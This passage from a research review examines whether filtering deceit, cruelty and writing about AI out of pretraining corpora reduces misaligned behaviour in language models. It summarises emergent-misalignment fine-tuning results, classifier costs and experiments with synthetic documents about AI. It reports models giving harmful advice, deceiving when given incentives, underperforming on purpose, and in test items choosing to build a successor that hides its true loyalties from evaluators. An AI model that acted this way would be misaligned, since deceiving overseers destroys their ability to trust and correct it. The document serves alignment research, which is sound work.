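### Reading about villains is not enough

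Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. For each of three features, they chose 1,000 suitable documents, had a language model write a question that each document could answer, and removed web clutter while keeping the original wording as far as possible. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new question and answer on the theme of each document. They did the same with documents chosen at random. The results for Gemma 3 illustrate the pattern. They all use the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

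| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents that activate the feature | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written documents chosen at random | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic answers based on the first group | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |
| Harmful medical advice, for comparison | 35.00% | 5.42% |

The 4.58% rate of misaligned answers was the highest that human-written documents produced in any model tested, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on half as many documents at a lower learning rate left Gemma 3 mostly coherent, but only 0.83% of its answers were misaligned. The selected documents were not consistently more harmful than random ones, and in Gemma 2 the random documents did slightly more harm at the higher learning rate.

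The synthetic answers worked much better, and the choice of documents mattered. Across the four comparisons that Vetter and colleagues could make, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high when the synthetic data came from the selected documents. They note that the evidence is weaker than it appears from the statistics, because each comparison used repeated answers from a single fine-tuned model to just eight questions.

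Text about villains may supply the persona behind an assistant's harmful behaviour, but training on more of it doesn't turn the assistant into a villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. A fan page about a tyrant teaches a model how tyrants talk, but not how assistants talk. An example in which an assistant gives a user cruel advice connects that way of talking to the assistant's role. This would fit the *Story Imprinting* experiments, in which an assistant copied helpful advisers more readily than dismissive characters.

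If that is right, removing villains from the pretraining data might still help, because fine-tuning would have fewer villainous traits to attach to the model. Vetter and colleagues could not afford to test this. They found documents that activate the features, which doesn't prove that such documents created them. They also searched a substitute corpus, because the developers of the four models have not published their training data.

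It is also unclear why the synthetic answers worked. Unlike the web documents, they were written as replies to a user, and a language model wrote them. The reply format alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the bad human data that Wang and colleagues tried also had a question-and-answer format. That data, which included wrong solutions to mathematics problems and real code with security flaws, caused less than 1% misalignment in models that stayed coherent and hardly activated the toxic persona feature. But a wrong solution is usually an honest mistake, and nobody in these experiments tried thousands of deliberately harmful replies written by people.

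Some evidence, however, suggests that ordinary human writing can do some harm. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on a similar amount of text from Reddit. Alignment scores fell to between 70% and 80% with the Moltbook posts, and fell in much the same way with the Reddit text. But a modest fall in a score is weaker evidence of harm than a model that recommends robbing banks.

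### How early the personas form

Whether filtering can leave no villainous character for fine-tuning to bring out also depends on how much text a model needs to learn one. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined saved copies of OLMo 3 from different points in its training. They had each copy continue passages about a character who means to cause harm and passages about a harmless one, then subtracted the average activation for the harmless character from the average for the harmful one. This gives a direction, much like a feature, that researchers can use to steer the model.

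Researchers could extract a working "evil" direction from OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of pretraining, and it still steered the finished assistant after all its post-training. The early direction was crude and changed considerably later, but the model needed very little of the corpus to form a usable representation of an evil character. If the amount of relevant text matters, rather than its share of the corpus, a filter that removed 99% of that text would still leave more than four times as much as OLMo 3 had been trained on by that point.

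Tice and colleagues added or removed text about AI before pretraining, but this didn't protect their models from emergent misalignment. When they later fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, including those that had behaved best beforehand. The researchers did not remove text about villains in general, so a broader filter might do better.

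### Doubts about the villain

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that a change of character is the whole explanation. They propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent. They asked four models to play 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each person.

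After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme and less consistent answers. GPT-4o originally chose one of the two ends of the scale 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, so harmless fine-tuning explains only part of the change.

Costa and Vicente also had the original versions of three models play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. In character, the models rated care and fairness low. The versions fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both high, and they generally rated loyalty, authority and purity higher than the originals had. None of the eight characters produced this pattern of ratings, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply turned the assistant into one of them.

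But all eight were openly harsh, and a hypocrite like Iago would rate kindness highly if asked. Costa and Vicente say collapse can happen alongside a shift towards a darker persona, and their results don't rule out such a shift. But if they are right about collapse, removing villains from the corpus would address only part of the problem.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They could predict how evil a model's answer would be from the distance between the question and the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. They also found no single direction for misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. This is hard to reconcile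 with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined.

Harmful behaviour can arise even from harmless training data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports emergent misalignment in a Llama model after fine-tuning on 5,000 statements of unpopular taste in art, music and colours, which no filter for deceit or cruelty would remove.

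### From features to a filter

If a developer who accepts the persona account cut the documents that most activate the harmful features, the training data would lose victims' accounts of abuse, political satire and many fan pages. It would also lose some text that few people would miss, such as adult advertising, which Vetter and colleagues found activates certain features strongly through its urgent calls to action.

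The search would also be slow. Vetter and colleagues took about eight days to scan one million documents with Gemma 3, their largest model. At that rate, the 38.7 billion documents that remained after the *Olmo 3* pipeline would take nearly 850 years on the same hardware. A large company could divide the work among thousands of processors, or score a sample and train a small classifier to predict the scores. The classifier would need much less computation, but it would add its own mistakes to those of the features, as HarmFormer added its own to those in the GPT-4o labels it learned from.

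## Choosing what to cut and counting what the corpus loses

Whatever the scoring method, someone first has to decide which documents the filter should remove. A classifier learns this from labelled examples, so a vague labelling rule produces a vague filter. Developers have mostly kept to rules that are easy to state. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal data from a pretraining corpus, and leaves filters for other individual harms to the future. A rule for deceit or cruelty is harder to write because it has to separate a fraud from a news report about the fraud.

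### Text that promotes harm and text that discusses it

Mendu and colleagues divided harmful pages into toxic ones, which promote harm, and topical ones, which discuss it. To estimate how common each kind is, they had GPT-4o label three million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The last two are corpora that other developers made by filtering Common Crawl. Each cell of the table gives the share of pages that were toxic, followed by the share that were topical.

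| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.3% / 2.8% | 0.3% / 3.5% |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.6% / 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.7% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
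| All categories | 4.1% / 3.44% | 2.1% / 6.81% | 3.9% / 10.63% |

The better-curated corpora contain a much larger share of topical text, which Mendu and colleagues attribute to the pages that quality filters remove. Common Crawl is full of shopping pages, which seldom discuss harm. C4 and FineWeb drop many of them, so news, health and law make up more of what is left, and those subjects involve violence, crime and illness. A filter that discarded two pages in three, none of them topical, would triple the topical share from 3.44% to about 10.3%, which is close to FineWeb's figure.

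*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found the same overlap when it sorted web documents by quality. News articles on sensitive subjects were often well written but also scored high for toxicity. The paper gives this as the reason earlier toxicity filters had made models less accurate. FineWeb has nearly three topical pages for every toxic one, so if a filter can't tell them apart, most of what it removes would be text the developer wanted.

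These categories cover little of the deceit described so far in this report. The closest are disinformation and, under illegal activities, detailed guides to financial fraud, but most of the toxic pages about illegal activities concern hacking and smuggling. GPT-4o did flag one page with the plainly malicious advice to send a man a photo of a faked pregnancy test and copy in his girlfriend. But none of the five categories covers a mother's letter that makes her son feel guilty for moving away, or a landlord's false claim that another tenant is coming to see the flat at four. The figures for toxic text are therefore a poor measure of the polite deceit in a corpus, and probably much too low.

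### Dangerous knowledge is an easier target

Filtering has worked best on technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had identified as relevant. They kept a term only if a large enough share of the papers that used it were relevant. The final list has 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "canarypox virus", and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

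The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in tests, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was relevant. Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. In the last stage of training, which used a smaller and more scientific set of documents, adding this review cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. A more lenient setting of the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

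They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same number of tokens. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests of dangerous knowledge in the table. In the second test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, which makes it harder to guess from the wording of the options.

| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
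|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with review in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models lost most of the dangerous knowledge and almost nothing else. The higher average in the bottom row comes mainly from one test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models had less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one. The version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total needed for training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the group that led the project, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, since the models performed well despite losing so much harmless text.

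Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules, had an F1 score of 0.96 but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. Filtering lowered the trained model's accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

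When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the model's knowledge of weapons rose slightly. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real web pages were too different from these. This problem would be worse with deceit. A developer can easily have a model write a thousand obvious scams, but a classifier could score very well on them and still miss most of what real liars write.

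Chen and colleagues suggest filtering for misaligned behaviour next, but did not try it. They would remove AI research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive, scheme or sabotage, and documents that encourage an AI to do so. This is a far narrower target than deceit in general. Research papers about scheming come from a small field with its own vocabulary, so, like virology papers, they should be easier to identify than deceit in a play such as *Othello*.

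O'Brien and colleagues think their filter succeeded where attempts to filter out toxicity had not because it targeted knowledge rather than conduct. A model can learn a precise fact about a virus only from the few documents that contain it, but it may pick up a tendency to be toxic from almost anywhere, since that doesn't require any precise knowledge. People also disagree less about what to do with dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols because none of them benefits from having it in a corpus. That reason doesn't apply to newspapers or novels, which developers do benefit from including.

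### Cutting tokens instead of documents

A harmful passage often sits inside a useful document, as the fraudster's email did in the court opinion. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the passage. They point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted a sentence or two of it. A filter that drops whole documents would have to discard all those pages to remove the French.

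Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and aimed to remove it while keeping biology. To label individual tokens, they selected 600 sparse autoencoder features that respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighbouring tokens counted too if they activated at least one, so that the label would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads text in both directions, then ran it over the corpus.

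One way to use the result is to replace every medical token with a placeholder. The other is to leave the text as it is but exclude the medical tokens from the loss, so the model reads them without learning to produce them.

With the medical tokens replaced, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were dropped instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse on biology and were unaffected in other subjects. One answered a health question with the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The advantage grew with model size, although all these models are small by current standards.

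Token filtering removed more medical skill than document filtering did, even though its classifier was less accurate. The token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, against 0.941 for the document classifier. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents was precise enough to make up for the extra mistakes.

The second way of using the labels would suit stories especially well. A developer could keep Iago's lies in the text of *Othello* but exclude them from the loss, and the model would still learn to predict how Othello reacts. The same method could keep a negotiator's bluffs as context for the other side's replies. But someone would have to mark which tokens belong to each lie.

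### Whether a lie has tokens of its own

Much medical writing can be recognised from its words, because terms like "catheter" and "leishmaniasis" rarely appear in text about anything else. But a seller who falsely says "this cost me $2.50" uses the same words as one who says it truthfully.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and those trained without medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered one. They suggest that the filtered models only had to separate tokens they had practised predicting from tokens they hadn't. They add that this wouldn't work for toxic language, because a model meets the same words in harmless contexts. The problem is greater for lies, which lack even the slurs and threats found in toxic text. Rathi and Radford still guess that their results will extend to filtering for misalignment, though they didn't test this.

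Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested whether deception leaves any trace in writing. They asked people to argue in favour of a statement and to report whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if everything in the argument was true. People can persuade themselves by arguing, so for two of the three collections, one in German and one in English, the researchers recorded writers' beliefs before and after writing.

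Psychologists have proposed many signs of lying, such as vaguer descriptions or fewer uses of "I". None of the usual signs correlated meaningfully with deception in these arguments, and classifiers that had done well on older datasets scored close to chance. Velutharambath and colleagues think those datasets often contained accidental clues to which texts were deceptive. In some, for example, the honest hotel reviews came from websites, while researchers had asked people to write the false ones, so a classifier could succeed by telling the two sources apart.

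Language models did no better. They labeled most of the arguments honest, and larger models had the same bias. When asked to reason step by step, the models made the opposite error and labeled too many of them dishonest. Their explanations showed that they often judged honesty by whether the facts were right.

However, these writers had nothing to gain from lying, and a real fraudster has to ask for something. The invented currency fund promises 3% a month, which compounds to nearly 43% a year, and anyone who knows what investments normally earn has reason to be suspicious. A newer model that knows more about the world would catch more lies of this kind, but it still couldn't tell what the seller paid. A filter for deceit will therefore probably find lies about things that other people know and miss many lies about what the writer paid, wants or feels. Cruelty is somewhat easier to detect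 because it usually shows in what people say or do to each other, but a classifier that looks for cruel language would still miss the Wannsee minutes.

A developer could rank documents by how they are likely to change the model instead of judging their honesty. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does this for post-training data by predicting which examples will cause faults such as flattery or deliberate underperformance. In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed a moderation filter. Misalignment rose by 0.13 with no further filtering, by 0.12 after filtering with a standard classifier and by 0.09 after filtering with the predictions. Deleting half the conversations at random made it rise by 0.21. The predictions helped, but the differences are small, and a pretraining corpus is millions of times larger than this dataset.

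### What a classifier's mistakes cost

Even a very good classifier makes a costly filter when most documents are innocent. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that contain the behaviour, $t$ the share of these that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of all other documents that it wrongly flags. The filter then removes a share

$$R = \pi t + (1 - \pi) f$$

of the corpus. Of the documents it removes, a fraction $\pi t / R$ really contained the behaviour, and it leaves behind $\pi(1 - t)$.

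Suppose that 3% of documents contain the behaviour, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are better than most of those that Mendu and colleagues measured. The filter removes

$$R = 0.03 \times 0.95 + 0.97 \times 0.05 = 0.0285 + 0.0485 = 0.077,$$

or 7.7% of the documents, and only 37% of those contained the behaviour. It misses 0.15% of the corpus. If all documents are the same length and the corpus has 10 trillion tokens, then 15 billion tokens of the unwanted documents remain, and the developer has also thrown away 485 billion tokens of innocent ones.

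Those 15 billion tokens might be enough to teach a model the behaviour, since OLMo 3 formed a usable "evil" direction early in pretraining.

A developer can make the classifier stricter or more lenient, but reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The rates in the next table are invented.

| Share with the behaviour | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Corpus removed | Removed documents that had the behaviour | Unwanted tokens left, of 10 trillion |
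|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 5% | 7.7% | 37% | 15 billion |
| 3% | 99% | 20% | 22.4% | 13% | 3 billion |
| 3% | 80% | 1% | 3.4% | 71% | 60 billion |
| 0.05% | 95% | 5% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 0.25 billion |

The last row uses the frequency that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for extremist speech, one document in 2,000. At that frequency, more than 99 of every 100 documents removed would be harmless. For the same reason, a classifier's results look better on a test set full of harmful examples than on the web. When O'Brien and colleagues added a sample of ordinary web pages to their test set, the share of flagged documents that were relevant fell from 58% to 44%.

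Checking the flagged documents with a second classifier should help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it also had the same error rates, the two together would remove only 2.95% of the corpus, and 92% of the removed text would have contained the behaviour. About 29 billion unwanted tokens would remain. But two classifiers tend to misclassify the same pages, such as a news report full of quotations, and Chen and colleagues' second step made their filter worse.

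Rathi and Radford measured how labeling errors affect a trained model by deliberately flipping some of their token labels. When few labels were wrong, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a weak classifier by filtering very aggressively and training a larger model. The larger model learned the wanted skills from the remaining harmless text, though some of those skills still suffered. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) simulates the same trade-off with children's stories in English and Spanish, where the filter is meant to remove the Spanish, and any English removed by mistake leaves the model less to learn from.

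Long documents are the most likely to be removed by mistake. Many classifiers can read only a limited amount at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split documents into pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece scored too high. A novel of about 130,000 tokens makes 16 pieces of the size their classifier could read. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes were independent, a harmless novel would have a 56% chance of removal ($1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$), compared with 5% for a one-page email.

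### Three rules and what they remove

The size of the loss also depends on which kinds of text the developer cuts. The narrowest rule removes only committing text, which itself deceives, manipulates or abuses someone. A wider rule also removes teaching text, such as sales manuals and guides to phishing. The widest rule also removes everything that depicts or reports the behaviour.

Nobody has counted these kinds of text directly, but the categories used by Mendu and colleagues give a rough minimum. Toxic pages about hate, ideology and illegal activities can stand in for text that commits harm. Topical pages about illegal activities, which include security advice, can stand in for text that teaches it. Topical pages about hate and ideology can stand in for text that reports it. These categories leave out polite deceit and most fiction.

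Other studies have sorted web pages by format, which allows a more realistic guess. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), tutorials make up 15.9% of a filtered web corpus. Most cover subjects like baking or spreadsheets, so suppose one in ten teaches persuasion, bargaining or security. *Organize the Web* (2025) puts news articles at 9.0%, nonfiction writing at 6.6% and creative writing at 1.9%. Suppose half of the news, a fifth of the nonfiction and four fifths of the creative writing contain deceit, manipulation or cruelty. Committing text stays at 3%, as in the example above. The last column applies the same classifier, which catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%.

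| What the developer cuts | Minimum, from Common Crawl to FineWeb | Guess from formats | Removed in practice, using the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing text | 1.2% to 1.8% | 3% | 7.7% |
| Committing and teaching text | 1.8% to 4.2% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Committing, teaching, depicting and reporting text | 3.7% to 9.8% | 11.9% | 15.7% |

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the last column comes to between 0.8 and 1.6 trillion. A developer who dropped every tutorial, news article, work of nonfiction and piece of creative writing, instead of judging individual pages, would lose about a third of the corpus. All these figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more, because they combine different corpora and depend on guesses about how often each format contains the behaviour.

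The narrow rule seems to remove far less text, but it is the hardest to apply. Classifiers can tell fairly well whether a page involves fraud, but this rule requires them to judge whether the page is meant to defraud its reader. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms came from pages that only reported harm, so the innocent documents that a filter removes will tend to be topical. In the worked example, these documents make up 4.85% of the corpus. If all of them came from topical text, a corpus like FineWeb would lose almost half of its topical pages. A developer who set out to remove only the frauds could also remove much of the journalism about fraud.

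Token counts also don't show which parts of a story a filter removes. For *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 25,000 short passages from the Dolma corpus for features such as how central conflict is and how far the reader shares a character's point of view. They then trained small classifiers to copy its ratings and ran these on about 13 million passages. The features varied a good deal within each source, so Johnson and colleagues consider decisions about whole sources too coarse. A developer could use the classifiers to score a corpus before and after filtering and see, for instance, whether the filter had removed most of the passages that show a character's thoughts during a conflict.

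### How much the lost text matters

Losing 8% or even 16% of a corpus need not hurt a model much, since developers already discard most of the web. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on general tests after a similar loss, but the filter removed largely technical biology and text that resembled it.

The usual tests might not detect the loss of fiction. *Organize the Web* describes training small models on many different mixtures of text and using the results to predict which mixture would score best. For MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, the best mixture cut creative writing from 1.9% to 0.4% and pages about literature from 4.9% to 1.5%, while raising pages about crime and law from 3.1% to 5.7%. For HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the best mixture also contained less fiction than the original corpus. A developer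 who relied on these two tests would conclude that novels add little, though neither test measures the skill at keeping track of people that Roland and So found in their model trained on novels.

Other evidence suggests that discarding text does more harm as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared an unfiltered random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the sample, one that removed repetitive text kept 45.3%, and one that required a few common English words kept 50.4%. Two complete pipelines, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, kept 13% and 2.1%. The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and measured the models' loss on other English web pages and on synthetic educational text.

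Unfiltered text was the worst choice when training used little computation. With enough training, though, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. Even adding web pages with their words shuffled eventually helped a model of that size, except in the largest amount the researchers tried. They suggest that only a large enough model has room to keep bad text from interfering with what it learns from good text.

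Mohri and colleagues project that the whole of Common Crawl, unfiltered, would start to outperform RefinedWeb at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Until then, they expect filtering for quality to remain useful.

Their experiments also provide little direct evidence about deceit. The filters they tested remove foreign languages, repetition and poor writing, so most of the text that turned out to be valuable had nothing to do with lying. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to cause harm if there are enough of them, since a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. They think such text is too rare in Common Crawl to matter much. In a small check of pages related to exam questions, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer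 as contradicting it.

However, a model can learn to deceive without learning any false facts, and prediction loss would not reveal it. Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, not how the models would treat a user. When a fraudster's email promises 3% a month, the next sentence probably demands quick payment. A model that has read thousands of such emails will predict that sentence more accurately, so its loss will be lower, which counts as an improvement in these experiments.

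## Training on the filtered text and testing whether the behaviours are gone

After filtering a corpus, a developer still has to train a model on it and test whether the model deceives, manipulates or mistreats people. A model that answers honestly in a test may be unable to deceive, able to deceive but not inclined to, or honest only until somebody fine-tunes it, rewards it for results or shows it a bad example. The model's ability to deceive, its inclination to do so and the durability of its honesty need separate tests, because a filter could succeed on one and fail on the others.

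### Ability, tendency and relearning

The simplest test of ability is to ask the model to deceive. A researcher can tell it to write the invented fraudster's email, or to play a seller who hides a fault in a car, and then check whether a reader would believe the result. A refusal is weak evidence that the model can't deceive, because post-training can teach a model to decline something it could do. The researcher can avoid this problem by testing the base model, or by measuring how well the model predicts real lies that weren't in its training data. A model that had learned nothing about deceit should be bad at predicting what a deceiver writes next.

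To test a model's tendency to deceive, researchers need a situation in which deceit would benefit the model but nobody asks for it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares this kind of test with one that tells the model to deceive. Gemini-2.5-Flash often deceived when told to, but much less often when it only had an incentive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained highly deceptive without any instruction. One kind of fine-tuning made a model's lies more successful without clearly changing how often it lied under an incentive, so a good test records both how often the model lies and whether the listener believes it.

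The test scenario can itself prompt the deceit. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models played the role of an automated trading system called Alpha. One prompt gave only the role, while another added an objective and circumstances that could motivate concealment. Deceit that appears only with the second prompt probably comes from the circumstances. Deceit that appears with the role alone could still come from pretraining, a possibility the paper leaves open. Researchers could test this by training two models on corpora that differ only in how much deceit they contain.

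The natural test of relearning is to fine-tune the filtered model and an unfiltered one on the same small amount of deceptive text. If both become deceptive after the same number of examples, the filter has not made the behaviour harder to acquire. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on a similar test for dangerous biology, but dishonesty may return much faster. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that honesty fell by more than 20% when only 1% of otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data was misaligned. The size of the effect depends on the measure, however. With 30% misaligned data, the overall deception rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark rose only from 25.7% to 30.6%. These models had also been trained on unfiltered text, so the fine-tuning may have revived behaviour they had already learned.

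| Measurement | What it bears on | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to deceive while playing a role | Whether it can | A trained refusal looks like inability |
| Loss on real lies that the model has not read | Whether it can | Most words in a lie are easy to predict anyway |
| An incentive to deceive, with no instruction | Whether it does | A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well |
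| Fine-tuning on a few deceptive examples | Whether it picks deceit up again | The model may have had the ability all along |
| Rewarding results, or showing it deceit that others accepted | Whether it picks deceit up again | The model may copy a method without understanding it as deceit |

### Removing what the corpus says about AI

Tice and colleagues' experiment on writing about AI is probably the closest anyone has come to a full test of this kind. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Each model cost about $35,000.

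Their filter used lists of words. It removed any document containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For other terms, such as "robot", it removed a document only if the document also contained a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the later text. The researchers repeated some of the remaining documents to replace what was removed, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts of text. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, and designed the lists to catch all 230 documents about hostile artificial or other non-human minds in a labelled sample.

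The models answered 4,174 test questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification, or loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety.

The researchers trained two more models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well in situations like those in the questions, and the other's described systems behaving badly. The researchers wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions based on the textbook, so the answers to these could show whether the effect extended to situations the documents did not target. The table gives the share of questions on which each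 model chose the harmful action. For the figures after post-training, the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
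| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

On both sets of questions, adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the base model's harmful choices far more than filtering did. Combining the two methods made little further difference after post-training, when the rate of harmful choices on the article questions was 7.3%. Tice and colleagues concluded that the small extra benefit did not justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

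The added documents included research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts as well as fiction. Collections made up only of stories worked much less well. One was a set of out-of-copyright books rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast artificial companion. The researchers suggest that too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. The successful documents also closely resembled the article questions, which may explain part of their effect. The textbook results suggest that resemblance isn't the whole explanation, though the textbook covers many of the same dangers.

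Much of the benefit of filtering disappeared after post-training. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the article questions shrank from 14 percentage points to 6, and to 4 when the prompt only explained how to answer. The 6-point gap is about twice its standard error, which accounts only for differences in prompt wording because the researchers could not afford to train each model more than once. The filter probably made the finished assistant somewhat better behaved, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for adding good examples.

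On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think its answers moved towards chance because it had learned too little about the role of an AI system. Post-training removed most of the personality differences. On seven general tests, the filtered assistant scored one point lower on average than the unfiltered one.

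The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training and the second best afterwards. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. But when the researchers added such documents only during the last 9% of training, the finished assistant chose the harmful action 42% of the time, more often than the assistant trained on unfiltered text. The researchers do not have a clear explanation for the difference.

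The models kept their levels of misalignment as they were fine-tuned on another 1.9 million harmless conversations, which covered multiple-choice questions and Python code. Changing the corpus had altered how the models tended to behave, but the earlier results on emergent misalignment showed that they could still learn to behave badly from harmful fine-tuning.

Almost all human deceit stayed in the corpus, so these experiments don't test the effect of removing it. The filter's list of negative words included "deceives", but it counted the word only if the same document also mentioned an artificial or other non-human mind. The fraudster's email and *Othello* would both have passed. All four models were therefore trained on roughly the usual amount of text about people lying, and one of them still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time. An assistant may not need a corpus free of human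 liars if it is trained on enough text about how AI systems should behave. However, picking the better of two written options is much easier than staying honest through a long negotiation, and these models were too small for more realistic tests.

### Removing abusive text and putting it back

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the removal of abusive language more directly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered corpora. For one set of models, they removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective, the toxicity classifier described earlier. Stricter thresholds produced models that generated less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity. The researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this did not fully make up for the removed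 documents.

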